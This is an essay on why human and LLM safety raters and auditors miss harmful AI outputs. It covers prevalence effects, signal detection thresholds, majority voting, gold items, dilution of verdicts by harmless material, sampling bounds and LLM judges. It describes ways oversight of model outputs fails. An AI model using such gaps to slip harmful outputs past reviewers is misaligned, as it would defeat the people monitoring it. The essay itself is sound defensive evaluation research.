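The order still affects each individual score, which matters if a developer trains on single labels or sends a response for further review after one flag. Separate orders can also increase disagreement, because two raters judge the same response after seeing different ones. The Estonian dataset used separate orders, and its creators think this may explain some of the differences between their annotators. Developers therefore have another reason to be careful about removing outlying scores.

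A random order also doesn't prevent raters from gradually becoming stricter or more lenient. It spreads the change evenly over the items, so comparisons between groups of items remain fair, but the overall rate can still be wrong. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes a small example, in which two annotators labelled a stylistic habit in research papers as annoying or not. One of them called 5.6% of recent examples annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. Both annotators also saw 80 items twice without being told. One gave 61 of them the same label both times, and the other 67. Hidden repeats like these would let a developer check whether safety raters have become more lenient during a project. This is especially useful for measuring how often a model produces harmful responses, because a fair comparison between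 two models doesn't establish that rate.

Comparing averages of yes-or-no labels can also mislead. Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, studied language models that accepted or rejected research proposals in shuffled batches. One model accepted 73.0% of proposals that came right after a rejection and 66.6% of those that came right after an acceptance, the same kind of negative dependence that Mathur and colleagues found in people. Li and Ding show that shuffling and averaging can still identify the best item, given enough batches. But this method can give the wrong answer about which of two groups is better on average, and more data then makes the wrong answer look more certain.

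Acceptance rates don't rise in a straight line with quality. On the logistic scale, a quality of 0 means an even chance of acceptance. If every item in one group has a quality of 1, the judge accepts 73% of them. If half the items in another group have a quality of 3 and half have −1, the average quality is also 1, but the judge accepts only 61%. Li and Ding recommend estimating quality with a model that includes the influence of earlier ratings. For finding the best item, they also suggest a balanced set of orders in which each item appears equally often in every position and directly after every other item. With 20 items, this takes 20 orders.

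Shuffling a batch doesn't change which items are in it, so it can't remove the contrast that Parducci described. The response of severity 6 outranks 18 of the other 19 wherever it appears in the order. To spread that effect evenly across models, a developer also has to assign responses to batches at random. Otherwise, one model's outputs might always appear among mild responses and another's among severe ones.

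## What raters miss when harmful responses are rare

When harmful items are rare, people miss a larger share of them, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the 2005 study that began this research. In that study, people missed 7% of targets when 50% of searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

Harmful material can be very rare in practice. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers rated 2.7% of a random sample of posts from the social network Bluesky as unsafe, compared with 83.7% of posts that Bluesky's moderation system had already picked out. A rater could therefore see the same harmful post in a queue that is almost all harmless or one that is mostly harmful, depending on whether the posts were filtered first.

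### How much evidence a rater wants

Signal detection theory explains the prevalence effect by separating a rater's ability to tell harmful responses from harmless ones from her readiness to flag them. It assumes that each response gives her an impression of danger, x. Impressions of harmless responses average 0, those of harmful responses average d′ ("d prime"), and both vary with a standard deviation of 1. Some harmless responses therefore look worse than some harmful ones. The rater flags everything above a threshold t, so

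miss rate = Φ(t − d′) and false-alarm rate = 1 − Φ(t),

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z.

Suppose d′ is 2 and the rater wants to make as few mistakes as possible. A harmful response is e^(d′x − d′²/2) times as likely as a harmless one to give an impression of x. If a share p of the queue is harmful, harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by (1 − p)/p to 1, and she should flag a response only when her impression outweighs those odds. The best threshold is then

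t = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/p) / d′.

When half the responses are harmful, the logarithm is 0 and the threshold is 1. She misses Φ(−1) = 16% of the harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of the harmless ones. When a tenth are harmful, the odds are 9 to 1 and the threshold rises to 1 + 2.197/2 = 2.10. She misses Φ(0.10) = 54% of the harmful responses but wrongly flags only 2% of the harmless ones.

The rater can still recognise harmful responses as well as before. In a queue of 1,000 responses with 100 harmful ones, the higher threshold produces 54 misses and 16 false alarms, or 70 mistakes. The old threshold would produce 16 misses and 143 false alarms, or 159 mistakes. If all mistakes count equally, the higher threshold is the better choice, even though she misses more than half the harmful responses. At the 2.7% rate found in the random Bluesky posts, minimising total mistakes would mean missing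 79% of the harmful responses.

Mistakes in safety work rarely count equally. If a miss costs C times as much as a false alarm, the threshold becomes

t = d′/2 + ln((1 − p)/(pC)) / d′.

When p is 0.1 and C is 9, the logarithm is ln(0.9/0.9) = 0, so the threshold returns to 1 and misses fall back to 16%, but with 143 false alarms. At a prevalence of 2.7%, C would have to be 36 for the same effect. A developer who scores raters on plain accuracy sets C at 1, perhaps without meaning to. Incentives can help, since *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards reduced the prevalence effect.

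People don't follow the formula exactly. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports an experiment in which participants found 58% of targets when half the displays contained one, and 40% when a tenth did. False alarms fell from about 2% to 0.4%. These averages imply that d′ was roughly 2.3 at the higher prevalence and 2.4 at the lower, so participants' ability to tell targets from non-targets hardly changed. Their threshold for reporting a target rose by about 0.6, less than the rise of nearly 1 that the formula predicts.

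### The same misses from different causes

The prevalence effect and the dilution effect can both lead a rater to pass a harmful response surrounded by harmless material, but they have different causes. In dilution, irrelevant facts about the response make it seem less dangerous. The prevalence effect occurs when most other responses in the queue are harmless, and a rater may then fail to flag a harmful response even if it seems just as dangerous to them as it otherwise would.

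False alarms help tell them apart. The table starts from a rater with a d′ of 2 and a threshold of 1 and shows three changes that would each make her miss 54% of harmful responses. The last column uses the standard formula d′ = z(share of harmful responses caught) − z(false-alarm rate), where z is the inverse of Φ.

| What changes | Misses | False alarms | Measured d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16% | 16% | 2.0 |
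| The threshold rises to 2.10 | 54% | 2% | 2.0 |
| Dilution lowers the average impression of harmful responses to 0.9 | 54% | 16% | 0.9 |
| The rater passes 45% of all responses without reading them properly | 54% | 9% | 1.3 |

An experimenter could also separate the causes directly by putting the same response in queues with different shares of harmful items, or by adding harmless text to that response while keeping the rest of the queue the same.

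The best summary of the evidence supports a moving threshold. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search. Low prevalence made people much less willing to report a target, with a standardised effect of 1.80, while its effect on sensitivity (d′) was 0.13, small enough to be due to chance. The threshold shifted more when the gap in prevalence was larger. The true shift may be smaller than 1.80, because small studies reported the largest effects, a common sign that unimpressive results went unpublished. Caruso and colleagues also lacked usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified.

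*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* offers a rival explanation, that people's attention drifts when they go a long time without finding a target. The last row of the table shows roughly what that would look like. Mind wandering should lower d′, but Caruso and colleagues did not find a lower d′ overall. However, *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that people search less thoroughly when targets are rare, looking at fewer objects in each image. The equivalent for a rater would be to stop reading a long response early, and a larger penalty for misses would help only if it also made her read further.

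### From baggage to email

Most of this research used pictures, but the effect occurs among radiologists and airport screeners as well as students looking for shapes. In *When experience does not promote expertise*, security professionals missed fake identity documents when these were rare. In related experiments in *You shall not pass*, people comparing faces also made more of these mistakes, with relatively high confidence, when mismatches were rare. A developer who sends only uncertain decisions for a second review would miss such mistakes.

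The experiment closest to reading text used email. The security company Kaspersky describes a study in which the psychologists Sawyer and Hancock had 33 students handle messages, of which 1%, 5% or 20% carried malicious attachments. The rarer the attacks were, the more likely each one was to succeed. Each student handled 300 messages, so those in the 1% group saw only about three attacks, which is little data for estimating a miss rate. The students also had to notice threats while doing clerical work, whereas a safety rater's only job is to look for harm.

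Nobody seems to have varied the share of harmful model outputs in a queue and measured how many of them raters miss. The strongest evidence on labelling for AI comes from research in which people labelled blood cells.

### Why more votes can make it worse

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) begins with data from an earlier experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous "blast" cells and normal ones. After some practice, the students worked through blocks of images without feedback. The researchers told them before each block what share of the cells were blasts.

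In one version, with 39 students, blasts made up 25%, 50% or 75% of the cells. In the other, 57 students worked with 50% blasts and then with either 10% or 90%. As blasts became rarer, students missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. When 10% of the cells were blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them.

Epping and colleagues then simulated how a labelling company would combine answers. For each image, they drew seven students' answers at random and took the majority answer, repeating this 100 times. Majority voting reduced errors in most conditions, but at 10% prevalence it led to even more missed blasts than individual answers did, and larger groups did worse than smaller ones. At 90% prevalence, the same happened with false alarms.

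As with preference labels, a majority vote helps only when each voter is more likely than not to be right. If each of three people is right with probability p, the majority is right with probability

p³ + 3p²(1 − p).

The first term covers three right answers and the second covers two. A student who misses 51.1% of blasts identifies a blast correctly with probability 0.489. The majority of three such students will miss a blast 51.6% of the time, and the majority of seven will miss it 52.4% of the time.

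Those increases are tiny, but the formula treats every blast as equally hard to recognise. Majority voting adds far more misses on hard cases. If 70% of raters would miss a particular item, a majority of seven misses it 87% of the time. An unusual kind of harm that most raters fail to recognise could therefore disappear almost completely from the final labels, even though several raters had flagged it.

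### Changing what raters expect

Epping and colleagues next ran a field experiment on DiagnosUs, an app where people label medical images in contests for small cash prizes. The 290 participants classified the same kind of cells. The contest treated two thirds of the images as unlabelled, and 20% of these showed blasts. The rest were gold items. Participants learned the correct answer after each gold item, and only gold items counted towards the prizes.

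The researchers set the share of blasts among the gold items at either 20%, the same as in the rest of the stream, or 50%. They also had participants either give a yes-or-no answer or use a slider to give the probability that the cell was a blast. Each person took part in only one of the four combinations.

Balanced gold items reduced misses on the other images and increased false alarms, making the two kinds of error much more even. The stream was the same in every condition. Participants received feedback only on gold items, and these items apparently shaped their sense of how common blasts were.

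Under the threshold formula, someone who believes that half the cells are blasts when the true share is 20% acts as if a miss were four times as bad as a false alarm. Setting the share of harmful gold items can therefore take the place of telling raters how much worse a miss is. Suppose 2.7% of a queue is harmful and the developer considers a miss ten times as bad as a false alarm. Raters should then treat the 36 to 1 odds against harm as 3.6 to 1, as if they believed 22% of the queue was harmful. If raters based their belief on the gold items, 22% of those items should be harmful, and 50% would produce too many false alarms. Epping and colleagues tested only two shares and leave open which share is best when misses and false alarms are weighted differently.

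When 20% of the gold items were blasts, individuals who rated probability on a slider missed about as many blasts as those who answered yes or no. But when Epping and colleagues combined nine answers per image, averaging the probabilities led to far fewer missed blasts than using the share of yes answers. Two people who would both answer "no" may put the probability of a blast at 5% and 45%, and a yes-or-no label discards that difference.

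The researchers also corrected the probabilities afterwards, a step they call recalibration. They used the gold items to fit the formula

ln(f / (1 − f)) = α · ln(p / (1 − p)) + β,

which turns a stated probability p into a corrected one, f. A positive β raises every probability, and α makes the ratings more or less extreme. With α at 1 and β at 1.67, for instance, a rating of 36% becomes 75%. They first did this separately for each participant, then averaged nine corrected ratings, and finally fitted the formula again to the averages. The results below are for participants whose gold items were 20% blasts.

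| Labels | Blasts missed |
|---|---|
| One person, uncorrected | 35–40% |
| One person, corrected individually | about 60% |
| Nine people, yes-or-no answers | 28% |
| Nine people, corrected individually | about 55% |
| Nine people, corrected individually and again as a group | about 9% |

Correcting individuals' answers increased misses but reduced false alarms from 10–15% to about 3%. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person had too few gold items for a stable correction. Another likely reason is that an accurate probability for a rare event is usually low. If a cell's appearance is three times as likely in a blast as in a non-blast, but non-blasts outnumber blasts 4 to 1, the accurate probability that the cell is a blast is 3/7, or 43%. Since this is below 50%, the cell is labelled "not a blast".

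The average of nine such ratings is also 43%, even though the combined evidence would be strong if each person had noticed something different. Averaging loses that strength, as it does when someone averages facts about a person instead of adding them up. The group correction restored it. About three quarters of the images with an average rating between 29% and 43% were blasts, and the correction moved many of these above 50%. It also increased false alarms, but only to about 3%. Because the researchers applied the group correction only to ratings they had already corrected individually, the experiment doesn't show whether it would work as well by itself.

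The effects carried over to AI. Epping and colleagues trained image-recognition networks on each set of labels and tested them against the true answers on new images. Networks trained on labels from the balanced condition missed fewer blasts. With gold items at 20%, networks trained on yes-or-no labels missed 24% of blasts, slightly below the 28% missed in the labels, and those trained on the group-corrected labels missed the fewest. Training made the probabilities less accurate, so a developer who relies on them would have to check the model as well as its labels.

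A content moderator would gain less from the same error rates. If 27 of 1,000 responses were harmful, a moderator who missed 9% of those and wrongly flagged 3% of the rest would make about 25 correct flags and 29 false ones, so more than half the flags would be wrong. Three specialists supplied an agreed diagnosis for the cells, but model responses have no equivalent, and the correction can only be as good as the gold items. Epping and colleagues mention content moderation and security screening as areas where the bias may differ.

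Gold items take time that raters could spend on other work. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that a similar method, inserting extra test cases, did not improve detection over having two people screen every image. Developers shouldn't use balanced gold items to estimate how many harmful responses raters miss in normal work, since raters may do better when harm is common. Epping and colleagues recommend estimating this with a separate set that has the same share of positives as the real stream.

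### When rarity makes raters stricter

In experiments by Levari and colleagues, people rejected more of the ambiguous research proposals once unethical ones became rare. This seems to contradict the idea that raters miss more harmful responses when such responses are rare. Psychologists call the result prevalence-induced concept change, because people widen a category as its clear members become rarer.

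Judging the proposals is closer to rating work than judging blood cells is. The proposals averaged 25 words, and 84 students judged them. The share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4% in the group that became stricter. A typical ambiguous proposal was to give participants a plant, tell them it relieved itching when it actually caused itching, and record their reaction. The reverse also happens, at least for colours. When blue dots became more common, people called fewer borderline dots blue.

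*Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) reports both effects in the same people. The researchers showed 51 participants dots ranging from blue to purple. Half the dots came from the blue half of the range at first, but this share later fell to 10% without announcement. Once blue was rare, participants called fewer dots blue if they were told after each answer whether they were right, and more if they were not. A second experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes gave similar results, except that people who had the feedback first stayed cautious after it stopped.

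The researchers' explanation is that people try to keep their behaviour steady, but what they monitor depends on whether they get feedback. The earlier queue of 1,000 responses shows how this could work. If the rater keeps her threshold at 1 while the harmful share falls from a half to a tenth, 90% of her mistakes are now false alarms. With feedback, she notices this and flags less. Without feedback, she notices only that the share of responses she flags has fallen from half to 23%, and if she suspects she has become careless, she flags more.

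People can learn that a target is rare without feedback. The students in Epping and colleagues' first dataset had no feedback during the main task, but they knew the share of blasts in advance and still missed more when blasts were rare. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, tested 25 novices and 21 medical professionals who did not know the share. With feedback, both groups became more reluctant to report blasts when the share fell from 50% to 20%, though the change was smaller among the professionals. Without feedback, neither group's threshold for reporting blasts changed reliably.

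Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe conclude from earlier studies that concept change occurs most reliably when people have no feedback, don't know how common the target is, and lack a clear standard for recognising it. For example, people's definition of an unethical study widens much more easily than their definition of a gun. Even under favourable conditions, concept change seems weaker and less consistent than the prevalence effect. *How one block of trials influences the next* reports a large online study of skin lesions in which responses without feedback shifted in the direction of concept change, but by too little to rule out chance.

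Later work also questions how general concept change is. Albrecht and Spektor, in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, note that it has appeared in judgements of women's body size but not men's, which suggests that social expectations matter. They also report that Levari later reduced or removed the effect by adding more extreme examples of the rare category, as Parducci's range-and-rank formula predicts. Another reanalysis attributes the whole shift to previous items and answers, which influence judgements even when the mix of items stays constant. These explanations can overlap, since a rater's sense of the range comes from the items she has just seen.

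Albrecht and Spektor found the opposite bias in a small neural network they trained to classify items. When one category became rare, the network identified only 61% of its members but virtually all members of the common category. One would expect this from a system that learns to minimise errors, and it is closer to the behaviour of the accuracy-maximising rater than to that of Levari's participants.

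Concept change may also affect how items look to people, not only where they set a category's boundary. In *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, the mix of colours changed how similar people found them, even when nobody asked them to categorise the colours. A reminder to stay consistent may not correct such a change, which would fit the failure of warnings and payments in Levari's dot experiments. In Undark's *Why Our Brains Constantly Create New Threats*, Levari suggests defining categories as clearly as possible before starting.

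A clear written policy should limit changes in what safety raters count as a violation, but it won't stop them from learning that violations are rare and demanding more evidence before flagging one. Gold items with feedback can make raters even more reluctant to flag violations if few of those items are harmful. Caruso and colleagues found that the threshold shifted more in studies that gave feedback after every item, and *How one block of trials influences the next* found that people remained more reluctant to report targets after a block with rare targets and feedback. In the DiagnosUs experiment, feedback on a balanced set reduced misses because it taught people to expect more blasts.

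Raters could make both errors in the same queue. They might miss a dangerous instruction in an otherwise ordinary answer, because they rarely find one and read quickly, and flag a tasteless joke that they would have passed in a worse batch. The number of flags might hardly change, so a developer who watched only the flag rate would notice neither error. To detect both, the developer would need gold items that include borderline responses raters should pass as well as clearly harmful ones that are hard to spot.

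## One verdict on a whole batch in an audit

An auditor who gives a whole batch one verdict is judging the system that wrote it, so harmless responses can dilute the verdict in the original sense of the word. Whether a milder verdict is a mistake depends on the question the auditor has to answer.

### Average, frequency and worst case

An auditor may have to say how harmful the outputs are on average, how often harm occurs, or how bad the worst output is. Suppose two systems each write 1,000 responses. System X writes one response with a severity of 10, System Y writes ten with a severity of 1, and all the other responses have a severity of 0. Both systems have an average severity of 0.01, but Y produces harm ten times as often, and X's worst response is ten times as severe. Two careful auditors could disagree about which system is safer because one is judging how often harm occurs and the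 other is judging the worst output.

If X then writes another 1,000 responses, all harmless, its average severity and frequency of harm both halve. This justifies a milder rating on either measure if the new responses come from the same kind of use as the old ones. If somebody padded the batch with responses to requests for recipes and holiday plans, both figures would fall just as much, but X would be no safer on the prompts that caused concern. The worst case stays at 10 either way, so an auditor who rates it as milder because of the added harmless responses is making a dilution error.

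Extra responses cannot reduce the total amount of harm in a batch, but people often judge totals as if they were averages. In the negative footprint illusion, people estimate that a group of ordinary buildings does less environmental damage once some "green" buildings join it, although every additional building does some damage. In the related presenter's paradox, people who put a package together include minor extras because they expect these to add to its appeal, but people who evaluate the package average the extras in and value it less. Similarly, an auditor who lists ten trivial faults after two grave ones, expecting them to strengthen the case, may make the batch seem less harmful.

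### Serious side effects beside minor ones

American drug advertisements have this problem because they list common, minor side effects such as dry mouth alongside serious ones such as stroke. In *The Unintended Consequences of Argument Dilution in Direct-to-Consumer Drug Advertisements*, Sivanathan and Kakkar (2017) ran six experiments with 3,059 Americans to test how the minor side effects influence people's judgement of the serious ones. In one, 804 people listened to a real 78-second advertisement for an antidepressant. Half heard the full version, and half heard it without the three seconds that mention nausea, dry mouth and constipation. The table shows how participants in five of the experiments rated the severity of the side effects, on a scale from 1 to 7.

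| Drug and format | Serious side effects only | Serious and minor side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Cymbalta (depression), audio | 5.62 | 5.43 |
| Lunesta (insomnia), print advertisement | 4.41 | 4.09 |
| Abilify (depression), one-page fact box | 5.74 | 5.33 |
| Concerta (attention deficit disorder), text | 5.47 | 5.13 |
| Invented sleeping drug, short description | 5.85 | 5.52 |

Across the experiments, the minor side effects lowered severity ratings by 0.285 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.203 to 0.366. The effect is fairly small but very consistent.

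A lower rating would be correct if participants were judging the average side effect, since a dry mouth is milder than liver damage. But four of the experiments also asked about the overall risk of using the drug, and the longer lists lowered those ratings too. People who read the longer list for Concerta even rated the drug as safer to take (3.47 against 3.14). An additional side effect can't make a drug safer, so these participants seem to have answered a question about total risk with something like an average. Sanborn and colleagues' explanation for their ice cream experiments could also apply here, since people who saw only grave side effects may have imagined other grave ones. Nobody can calculate the right rating for these drugs, so we can't tell which group was mistaken.

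Inattention is a less likely cause. People who heard the full Cymbalta advertisement remembered more of the serious side effects than people who heard only the serious ones (3.18 against 2.78). Among those who heard only serious side effects, people who remembered more of them also gave higher severity ratings. Among those who heard the full advertisement, remembering more made no difference to the ratings. These results are unusually direct evidence that people can notice a danger and still give it too little weight.

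The invented drug allows a rough estimate of the weights. Its serious side effects were memory loss, depression, severe liver problems and suicidal thoughts, and the minor ones were headache and dry mouth. If each minor side effect has a value of 2 and the starting impression is negligible, the averaging formula gives

(4 × 5.85 + 2w × 2) / (4 + 2w) = 5.52,

so w is 0.19, or about a fifth of the weight of a serious side effect. Two such items do little damage. A hundred of them, at the same weight, would bring the rating down to about 2.7. Nobody has tested lists that long, and readers would probably give each item less weight as the list grew, but an audit can easily contain hundreds of trivial or harmless results.

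Sivanathan and Kakkar also found a way to prevent the effect. Another group saw the complete list for the invented drug with the serious side effects in larger, bold red type. Their average rating was 5.84, almost the same as when the list omitted the minor ones. No group saw the serious side effects alone in red, so the colour might have raised the ratings whatever else was on the list. In a separate comparison of 200 people, putting the minor side effects before or after the serious ones made no significant difference. An auditor who wants readers to take a grave failure seriously should therefore probably do more than put it first.

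It is less clear that the milder ratings would change anyone's decision. In three of the experiments, the minor side effects didn't directly make the drug more attractive. The researchers inferred an indirect effect, because people who considered the side effects less severe tended to like the drug more.

### Irrelevant evidence in financial audits

Financial auditors are the closest professional equivalent to people who audit AI systems, because they read large, mostly innocent files and then judge the company as a whole. In *Implications of Seemingly Irrelevant Evidence in Audit Judgment*, Hackenbrack (1992) gave auditors a fictional company's file and asked how much its risk of fraud had changed over a year. According to *A Reexamination of the Dilution of Auditor Misstatement Risk Assessments* (Perry, 2015), the file mixed events that raised or lowered the risk with irrelevant working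 papers, and the auditors also rated such events without the papers. They reported a smaller change in risk when the irrelevant papers were present. When the relevant events pointed towards fraud, irrelevant papers that made the company look good or bad diluted the judgement more than neutral ones did.

Hoffman and Patton (1997), in *Accountability, the Dilution Effect, and Conservatism in Auditors' Fraud Judgments*, also found dilution when auditors estimated the likelihood of fraud in six cases. Auditors who expected to defend their answers gave higher estimates overall but showed no more dilution than the other auditors, whereas students who expected to defend theirs did show more in Tetlock and Boettger's experiment.

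Glover (1997) found in *The influence of time pressure and accountability on auditors' processing* that time pressure reduced dilution but did not remove it. Auditors first read eight short cases and judged how likely each company was to have misstated what its customers owed. They then judged a long case that repeated the facts of one short case and added irrelevant ones. Auditors in a hurry seem to have concentrated on the facts that mattered. A deadline is riskier when reviewers have to read a response to know whether it matters, because they could skip harmful responses along with the rest. Perry suggests that moderate pressure helps auditors while greater pressure harms their work. In her own survey of 149 accountants, irrelevant facts lowered high risk ratings and raised low ones, but a heavy workload had no consistent effect.

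Experience may offer better protection. In *The Effect of Experience on the Use of Irrelevant Evidence*, auditors judged whether a company could stay in business. Irrelevant facts diluted the judgements of audit seniors, who have a few years' experience, but not those of managers and partners. If AI audits work the same way, dilution is less likely when the person who settles the overall rating has seen many such systems.

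A checklist meant to help less experienced auditors may make dilution worse. In *The impact of decision aid use on the dilution effect*, Wood asked 140 audit seniors from the largest accounting firms to rate the likelihood of fraud at a fictional textbook publisher on a scale of 0 to 9. Some files included six irrelevant facts, for example that the company had dropped one of its 11 holidays. These facts made no significant difference to the ratings of auditors without a checklist, but they lowered the average rating by 0.63 among auditors who first filled in a list of 19 warning signs. Wood suggests that the list encouraged auditors to compare the company with a typical fraudulent one and to treat anything that didn't match as reassuring.

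That result is tentative because the two groups differ significantly only on a one-sided test. In the version with a high risk of fraud, auditors with and without the checklist also gave nearly the same rating when the file contained irrelevant facts (6.50 and 6.60). The checklist users showed more dilution mainly because they gave a higher rating when the file contained only relevant facts (7.00 against 6.07). The checklist may have helped them see the risk of fraud, and the irrelevant facts may then have cancelled that benefit.

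Realistic files produced a different result. Lynch (2017), in *The Effects of Irrelevant Information and Minor Errors in Client Documents*, gave 97 public accountants simulated client records instead of a description of the client. Irrelevant information in the records didn't lower their estimates of how likely a misstatement was, but it did lead them to choose larger samples for further checks. That takes more time but would be a useful response in an AI audit. Waller and Zimbelman (2003), in *A cognitive footprint in archival data*, studied the question using archival data from real work. Nobody assigns irrelevant facts to real files at random, so it is harder to be sure what caused a mild assessment.

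Some of these differences may be due to how obviously irrelevant the facts are. Eilifsen, Kochetova and Messier (2017), in *Mitigating the Dilution Effect in Auditors’ Judgments Using a Frequency Response Mode*, gave 108 auditors and auditing students three warning signs about a client and asked how likely fraud was. They then added three facts that experienced managers had mostly classed as uninformative, and asked again. Some participants answered with a probability and others with a frequency (a number of cases out of a larger number). Facts favorable to the client lowered the probabilities by 25 percentage points on average and the frequencies by only 8.

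A second experiment, with 110 people, used more clearly irrelevant facts, and average estimates moved by about two points or less in every group. The managers who classified the facts for the first experiment had often disagreed about which ones indicated fraud, so some of its participants may have reasonably treated the flattering facts as weak evidence of honesty.

The larger drop may have brought people closer to the truth. Only 1% of clients in the scenario were fraudulent, and the researchers used about 8% as the benchmark for a correct estimate. The benchmark doesn't account for the three warning signs, so the correct figure was probably higher, by an unknown amount. Participants who gave probabilities started at roughly 60%. Asking for frequencies instead brought the first estimates closer to the benchmark in both experiments. An AI auditor could similarly estimate how many of 1,000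 conversations would contain harm, instead of giving the probability that the system is harmful.

### What a clean sample can show

Harmless responses do say something about the worst case until somebody finds a harmful one. If a share p of a system's outputs is harmful, and an auditor reviews a random sample of n, the probability that the sample contains at least one harmful output is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

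If one output in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%, chance of containing at least one harmful output. Such a sample contains one harmful output on average, but there is still a 37% chance that it contains none.

The reviewer also has to recognise the harmful output. If she misses a share m of those she sees, each output in the sample gives her only a p(1 − m) chance of finding harm, and the formula becomes

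1 − (1 − p(1 − m))^n.

A reviewer who misses half of the harmful outputs has a 39% chance of finding at least one in the same sample. That chance is the same whether the reviewer misses them because of dilution, low prevalence or fatigue.

If she finds nothing, the auditor can still calculate how common harm might be. The usual upper bound is the rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% probability. Setting (1 − p(1 − m))^n equal to 0.05 gives, to a close approximation,

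p = 3 / (n(1 − m)).

If reviewers catch every harmful output, finding none in a sample of 1,000 is compatible with a rate of up to three per 1,000. If they miss half, the bound doubles to six per 1,000. The table also shows how many outputs an auditor would need to sample for a 95% chance of finding harm that occurs once in 1,000 outputs.

| Share of harmful outputs missed | Chance of finding one in a sample of 1,000 | Upper bound after a clean sample of 1,000 | Sample needed for a 95% chance |
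|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 3 per 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 20% | 55% | 3.7 per 1,000 | about 3,700 |
| 50% | 39% | 6 per 1,000 | about 6,000 |
| 90% | 10% | 30 per 1,000 | about 30,000 |

The miss rate is itself an estimate. If an auditor plants 20 harmful gold items in the batch and the reviewers catch ten, the best estimate of the miss rate is 50%, but a 95% interval runs from about 27% to 73%. At a miss rate of 73%, the upper bound is 11 harmful outputs per 1,000, nearly twice the bound at 50%. Planting more gold items would narrow the interval, so it can help more than adding the same number of ordinary outputs to the sample.

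A second reviewer helps only if she notices harmful outputs that the first one misses. If two reviewers each miss half the harmful outputs independently, and the auditor investigates anything that either of them flags, together they miss a quarter and the bound falls to four per 1,000. If the same harmless-looking text misleads both, the second reading adds nothing. An overall miss rate can also hide a blind spot. Reviewers who miss half of all harmful outputs might catch every crude threat but no subtly wrong medical advice. If they then found nothing harmful in a sample, that would be no evidence about the medical advice.

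### Counts, worst cases and overall ratings

These calculations assume a random sample of the use the auditor cares about. Many AI audits instead choose prompts likely to expose a failure, which is a sensible way to look for the worst case but a poor way to measure how often failures happen. Google's complaint that Common Sense Media's prompts didn't reflect typical use is therefore a serious objection to a claim that children often get harmful answers, but a much weaker objection to a claim that the product will give a child a dangerous answer to a question a child might plausibly ask.

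Google's other objection, that many of the results could not be reproduced, applies to both claims but is weaker than it sounds, because language models can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt produces a dangerous answer 5% of the time, there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that ten repeats will all be harmless. A failure that doesn't recur may therefore be rare, or the company may have fixed it, or the auditor may have recorded it wrongly. Saved copies of the original answers would rule out a recording error, and counting failures over many repeats would help measure how rare the failure is.

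An overall rating is easier to interpret when such counts accompany it. The label "Unacceptable Risk" doesn't, by itself, distinguish frequent moderate failures from a few terrible ones. Common Sense Media gave four chatbots a single risk level for mental health support, so a parent can't tell from that rating whether one of them handles psychosis better than the others. A second figure can show what the first one doesn't, as the share of lowest safety scores did in OpenAI's comparison of o3 and GPT-5.

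Given the evidence on side effects and financial files, reviewers could record the number of harmful outputs, the number of outputs they read, how they chose the prompts and their miss rate on gold items before anyone discusses an overall rating. In the report, they could reproduce the worst outputs in full, separate from minor faults, and state which question the overall rating answers. No study has tested this layout on AI auditors, but it would let readers check whether harmless results had made the verdict on the worst case more lenient.

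Rating a batch by its worst response makes false alarms more likely, as does rating a long response by its worst passage. If reviewers wrongly flag only one harmless response in 1,000, a batch of 2,600 harmless responses has a 93% chance of containing at least one false alarm, which could be enough to condemn a safe product. Several people should therefore check any response that would decide the rating by itself. There are few such responses, so this takes far less work than reviewing the whole batch again.

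## Language models as raters of mixed material

Developers now leave much of this reading to LLM judges, language models that score or label outputs in place of human raters. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) write in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* that safety evaluation at scale depends almost entirely on these judges. LLM judges are also easier to experiment on than people, because a researcher can give a judge the same response with and without harmless text around it, and the judge keeps no memory of the first attempt.

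Current judges do fairly well when they see one item at a time. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared ten recent models' toxicity ratings of 521 sentences with the average ratings of 15 people on a scale from 1 to 7. Across all the prompts and scales tested, a judge's average score was off by only 0.16 points, while two widely used toxicity classifiers scored the sentences about 0.8 and 1.0 points too low. The judges were less accurate on individual sentences, where the typical error was usually more than half a point. The study excluded the most toxic sentences to protect the human raters, so its result is weak evidence about how judges rate severe material.

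### Harmful sentences in a long list

In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) ran the experiment that seems closest to dilution. They drew harmful and harmless sentences at random from collections of tweets and Wikipedia comments, numbered them, and asked a model to list the numbers of the harmful ones. Harmful sentences made up between 5% and 50% of the prompt, which ran from 600 to 6,000 tokens (words or parts of words). Each setting had 128 trials.

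Recall fell when the researchers kept the number of harmful sentences fixed and added harmless ones. But the share of sentences that the models flagged stayed close to the true share. That was not the case when the models judged sentences one by one. Llama 3 then flagged 37% of the Wikipedia comments as toxic, although only 11% were.

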